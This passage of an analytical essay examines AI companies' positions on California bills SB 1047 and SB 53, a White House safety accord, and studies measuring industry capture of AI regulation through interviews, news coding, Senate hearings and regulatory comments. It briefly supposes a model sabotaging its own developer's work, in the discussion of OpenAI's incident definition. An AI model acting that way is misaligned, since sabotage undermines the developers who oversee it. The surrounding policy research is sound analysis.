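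His objection depends on legislators extending the duties to smaller companies, since SB 53's main requirements begin at $500 million in revenue. A law would more likely affect OpenAI's large competitors. After the attack, OpenAI paid for new safeguards that it said had caused "great cost and delays", and a law would make Meta, xAI and Google bear similar costs. OpenAI would benefit from that, but the public would too if the safeguards work, and it would be odd to oppose a security rule because one company had adopted it first.

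The details of the request deserve suspicion. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but might exclude a model that sabotaged its own developer's work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, welcomed the request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53.

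OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. The company wants states to pass compatible laws that later become a federal standard. This is a change from 2024, when it opposed a state bill partly on the grounds that only the federal government should act. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

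California also considered two company-backed bills on outside checks. SB 813 dealt with independent organisations that would verify AI systems, and AB 1405 dealt with registering AI auditors. Ball had proposed a related bargain in 2025, in which developers could choose to be certified by government-authorised private bodies and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Supporters can argue that private experts would adapt faster than an agency, but developers might choose the most lenient certifier and still get the legal protection. Ball recognises this "race to the bottom" risk and includes safeguards against it, so whether such a law serves the public depends largely on who can dismiss a bad certifier.

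### Pacing, and the White House accord

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, and Altman agreed. An agreement among leading companies to slow down can look like a cartel, since firms that limit output together usually do so to raise profits. It could also preserve their lead if the rules stopped smaller companies from growing. But a limit on only the most capable models would help those behind catch up, so a company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to want one.

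A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web made a different objection. The employee said that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and that competitors such as xAI would never do so voluntarily. The employee was one of 1,134 people in the industry who had asked Washington for a way to slow the race. If the employee is right, voluntary pacing would fail for the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge, and governments would have to enforce a slowdown.

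On 29 September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. He had rejected binding guardrails earlier that month, so the companies were probably not the main reason the accord had no penalties. Signing also revealed little about the companies, because some had asked for a law and others had resisted one.

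### What a company's support can show

A company may support a law because it believes in it, wants to shape something it cannot stop, or expects the law to hurt its rivals more than itself. The letter of support can read the same in all three cases, but its timing gives a little evidence of the motive. Anthropic offered conditional support for SB 1047 while most of its competitors were trying to defeat it, whereas OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. One would expect late support from a company making the best of a law it could not prevent.

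The clauses are better evidence of a company's motives, but they rarely settle the question. Anthropic's offer to accept liability for catastrophes suggests sincerity, because it would have exposed the company to enormous claims. But courts would have judged a developer partly by the quality of its safety protocol, and Anthropic thought its own was among the best, so the offer could also have been calculated.

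A company can give better evidence by taking on a burden before the law imposes it on anyone else. OpenAI spent heavily on security after the Hugging Face attack, but by then it had little choice. When it asked California to require monitoring during training, it did not say whether it would monitor anyway if the legislature refused.

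## What systematic studies of industry influence found

People who argue about AI companies tend to cite the bill that suits their case. Critics can point to OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, and defenders can point to its later request that California strengthen SB 53. Several research teams have tried to avoid this selectivity by systematically collecting evidence from interviews, news reports, Senate hearings and letters to regulators. Their evidence fits the corrosive version of the charge better than the entry-barrier version, but none of it shows that companies changed a particular policy.

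### Interviews with policy experts

In January and February 2024, a few months after LeCun and Ng had accused companies of using fear to block competitors, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about American AI policy. They held 17 interviews, one with a group, and asked what AI regulation should achieve, what companies wanted from it and how companies were trying to get it.

The team found its experts through government and civil society institutions, published lists of AI policy specialists, Google searches and personal referrals. It sought a mix of backgrounds and political views, but did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and five were with academics and other researchers. The other ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them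 in the European Union or Britain.

The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels through which companies might influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI. These are the results for ten of the 15 channels in the final list:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials discuss and how they frame them | 15 |
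| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials, meet them privately or speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
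| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies flood officials with material | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall standards committees, or file lawsuits to hold up enforcement | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies threaten officials with lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Most of the agenda-setting the experts described was aimed against regulation. Companies told officials that rules would make the United States lose its race with China, or that safety conflicted with innovation. Some experts also worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would determine the form of later regulation. They were largely right about California, where SB 53 requires companies to publish documents of the same kind.

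The experts' main fear was that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, so they had no reason to seek protection. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This second argument works for start-ups that want to build the largest models, since the cost already keeps most of them out, but it is weaker for companies that build cheaper open-weight models, because a badly designed rule could still stop them.

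A former congressional staffer described a milder kind of entry barrier, in which large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law. This would cost them almost nothing but would force their competitors to adopt the same practices. The description fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 reasonably well, although the law's revenue threshold means the competitors affected are mostly other large companies.

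Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about the extent of the companies' influence. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture had occurred.

### What interviews cannot show

The table counts the interviews in which each channel came up, which doesn't show how well the channel works. Fifteen experts may have named agenda-setting because it is powerful, or because it is easy to notice and was on the list they were shown. The sample was not random and included nobody from a leading developer, who might have disagreed. Yackee's finding about food and drug rules is another reason for caution, since people who want more regulation and don't get it may be quicker to see industry influence.

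Interviews can reveal things that public records miss. Wei and colleagues used them because most information about industry influence is private, and they kept the experts anonymous so that they could speak freely. An executive at a think tank described attending dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition", which no lobbying disclosure would reveal. But because the executive is anonymous, outsiders can't check the story or ask what the officials at those dinners did afterwards.

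Wei and colleagues also cite Cheng and Tanglis (2024), who reported that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023 and that industry organisations had hired 85% of them. One of the experts said that 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry. These figures are good evidence that companies had more access than other groups. They would be more informative if compared with the same figures for banking or medicine, where companies also employ most of the lobbyists.

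The interviews are also more than two years old. In early 2024, only four experts thought donations were already an important channel. Another expected them to become one, which had happened by the 2026 elections.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. The team met every week for more than ten months to discuss news stories, and reviewed earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. From this it developed a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups:

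| Group | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take jobs in industry, or own part of a company they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards without other interested groups, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding existing laws, misinterpreting them, bribery |
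| Epistemic and discourse influence (shaping knowledge and public debate) | 10 | Exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its risks, governments adopting industry's framing |

Birhane and colleagues' list is broader than Wei and colleagues' definition of capture. A company that ignores copyright law when it trains a model may be breaking the law, but it is not influencing a policymaker. Elusion of law was the second most common group, after public debate, so some of what Birhane and colleagues counted would not be capture under the narrower definition.

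One of the two sources of articles was a private discussion forum where researchers had shared 100, from which the team drew 25 at random. Those researchers had deliberately collected stories about capture, and the discussions behind the list of mechanisms drew on the same kind of story, so it is unsurprising that all 25 articles contained at least one mechanism. They are useful for checking whether the categories are clear, but not for estimating how common capture is.

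The other 75 articles came from Reuters, which an earlier comparison of news outlets had rated the most reliable. The team searched Google News for articles on AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain during three periods, kept the relevant Reuters stories and took a sample from each period:

| Period | Events | Reuters articles | Average mechanisms per article |
|---|---|---|---|
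| October 2023 to February 2024 | Bletchley summit, final talks on the EU AI Act | 26 | About 2 |
| April to June 2024 | Seoul summit | 16 | About 2 |
| January to March 2025 | Paris summit | 33 | About 3 |

The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 of the Reuters articles contained none. In a summary on their laboratory's website, Birhane and colleagues say that all 100 articles appeared around these events, but the paper says this only of the 75 from Reuters.

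### How much the counts can bear

Two team members read each article separately before comparing notes. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35.

This is better than chance. Two people who each picked two of the 27 mechanisms at random would share at least one about 15% of the time, whereas these readers did so for 65% of the articles. But at that rate, one reader's count would often have differed from another's. In one example from the paper, the French developer Mistral formed a partnership with a German defence start-up, which one reader labelled economic coercion of a government and the other did not. The team then limited that category to explicit threats and dropped the label.

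The readers discussed every disagreement and excluded mechanisms on which they could not agree. This probably corrected many simple mistakes, but it could not correct an assumption the whole team shared. The team's members believe that governments should treat corporate capture as an emergency. Having a second team with different views apply the same instructions would be a much stronger test.

The choice of news source also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the movement of people between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. These gaps reflect how the sources report rather than what companies did. An investigative journalist may spend months tracing a private meeting, while a news agency mostly reports what people announced that day. News articles record what journalists noticed and thought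 worth publishing, so they are a poor measure of how often influence occurs.

The rise around the Paris summit has several possible causes. One extra mechanism in each of 33 articles comes to only about 33 more labels, many of which depended on judgement. The same period included the start of Donald Trump's second term and the shock of DeepSeek's cheap model, and either could have increased talk of deregulation without a summit. The team searched for AI policy in general, so many of the articles may not have been about the summit. The figures also cannot separate the effects of the Bletchley summit from those of the AI Act talks, because both fell in the same period.

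Birhane and colleagues say that their work is descriptive, that it does not measure how much capture occurs, and that it cannot connect the mechanisms to what regulators eventually did. The paper's title and its call for an emergency response go beyond description. Of the three questions about any case, the study gives some evidence on whether companies tried to influence policy. It does not test whether the outcome harmed the public, or whether it would have been different without the companies.

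The mechanism "government adopting industry framing" shows how hard it is to trace an official's views to industry. It appeared with arguments about competitiveness in eight articles. A minister who says that Europe must compete may have got this view from a technology company or held it for years. A reader of President Macron's speech in Paris could not tell how much of it came from industry.

### Justifications without catastrophe

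The team also recorded the arguments that people used to justify capture, and found at least one in 49 articles. It sorted them into 11 recurring types:

- **Harm to progress or prosperity:** regulation stifles innovation, makes companies less competitive, threatens the national interest or holds back a technology that everyone needs.
- **Bad rules:** regulation is red tape, laws are inconsistent, or lawmakers do not understand the technology.
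- **Other ways of proceeding:** governments should let the technology mature before regulating it, or leave companies to regulate themselves.
- **Limits on government:** regulation restricts people's freedoms, or the state should use AI to become more efficient.

The most common of the 11 arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, found in 16% of all articles, and that it is red tape, found in 15%. None of the 11 is based on fear of catastrophe. The closest is the national interest argument, which includes warnings about security, but the feared danger is that a country will fall behind in AI.

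The corrosive version of capture predicts these arguments, which all support fewer, later or voluntary rules. They appeared while companies were negotiating over the AI Act and attending the summits. They fit OpenAI's and Meta's lobbying against particular duties, and much of what speakers said on the main stages in Paris and Delhi.

The entry-barrier version instead predicts that companies would cite fear of extinction to justify strict rules, especially in the articles from late 2023, when LeCun and Ng were publicly accusing them of doing so. The absence of that justification counts against the accusation, but only slightly, because the study was poorly designed to find it. Its list of 27 mechanisms includes playing down risks and recruiting small firms to *oppose* a policy, but has no separate entry for exaggerating risks and none for asking governments to impose a strict policy. A reader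 classifying an article about Altman's proposal for a licensing agency would have had no obvious category for it.

The readers recorded justifications in their own words, so they could have written "fear of extinction" if they had seen it used as one. But they were looking for arguments that excused capture, and someone who thinks of capture mainly as escape from regulation may not count a call for regulation as an example. A fairer test would give readers categories for both kinds of capture and ask them to record every request a company made, including requests for stricter rules.

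Wei and colleagues' interviews are better evidence on this point, because the experts could name any goal they thought the companies had. They seldom named excluding competitors. But they were speaking about the United States in early 2024, and many worked for organisations more worried about weak rules than about strict ones. Founders of open-source start-ups would probably have mentioned entry barriers more often.

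### Safety language and the Senate hearings

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that a company can also weaken oversight while talking about safety. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues summarise the argument in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), writing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

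This would explain how warnings of danger and weak rules can go together, which is hard to explain with a simple form of either version. A company could agree that the risks are serious, propose its own tests for them, and offer those tests in place of a law, without needing to complain about red tape. Birhane and colleagues' category of "ethics washing", in which companies pose as guardians of safety without acting accordingly, covers part of this.

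The Seoul commitments are an obvious candidate for regulatory capture, although California and New York later based binding duties on safety frameworks. To establish capture in a given case, a critic has to show that the language of safety delayed a law rather than helped to produce one.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed how people talked about AI in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, who overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used stories about the effects of AI to support particular kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as anything from unworkable to anti-American.

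Her count of witnesses supports the complaint about access, since senators who mostly hear from one industry will tend to learn its view of the technology. It is weaker evidence of what the senators concluded. Altman asked for a licensing agency at the first of these hearings, so industry witnesses do not always argue for lighter rules. Congress did not adopt his proposal. To show that testimony changed senators' minds, a researcher would need to know what they thought before the hearings, or find the witnesses' arguments in later bills.

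### What companies put in writing to regulators

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite written comments before they issue the final version. These comments are a rare public record of what companies tell officials. In November 2026 Tran and colleagues published an analysis of 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

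The team wanted to know whether businesses were using comments to flood officials with technical material, which Wagner calls information capture. It used an AI model to find the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. Universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which cited websites most often.

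Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. The industry often demands evidence-based policy, but companies could supply more of the evidence regulators would need for it.

The comparison is, however, a limited test of information capture. The team held length constant, so it measured how many sources a comment contains for its size, but the total amount is what matters to an official overwhelmed by paperwork. The team also left out reports and other documents attached to the comments, where a company might put most of its technical material. And the result is not evidence against information capture in the broader sense that Wei and colleagues use, which includes withholding facts. A company that knew a great deal about its model but told the regulator little would also submit a comment with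 few sources.

Companies may also divide the work with their trade associations. The associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal and government sources far more often than the companies did. A company can send a short letter about its experience and let its association make the detailed legal case, so counting the two separately could make the industry look less well prepared than it is.

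Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and publishing before peer review is normal in AI research, so the difference is a reason to check such papers carefully rather than a sign of manipulation.

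Tran and colleagues report that early studies of American rulemaking found little sign of a business advantage, while later work by Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But in a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases in which they cited a comment, and that they often cited well-resourced groups whose requests they then rejected.

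None of that work is specifically about AI, and many of the 40 AI proposals have not led to a rule. For those that do, researchers can compare the draft with the final text to see whose requests the agency accepted.
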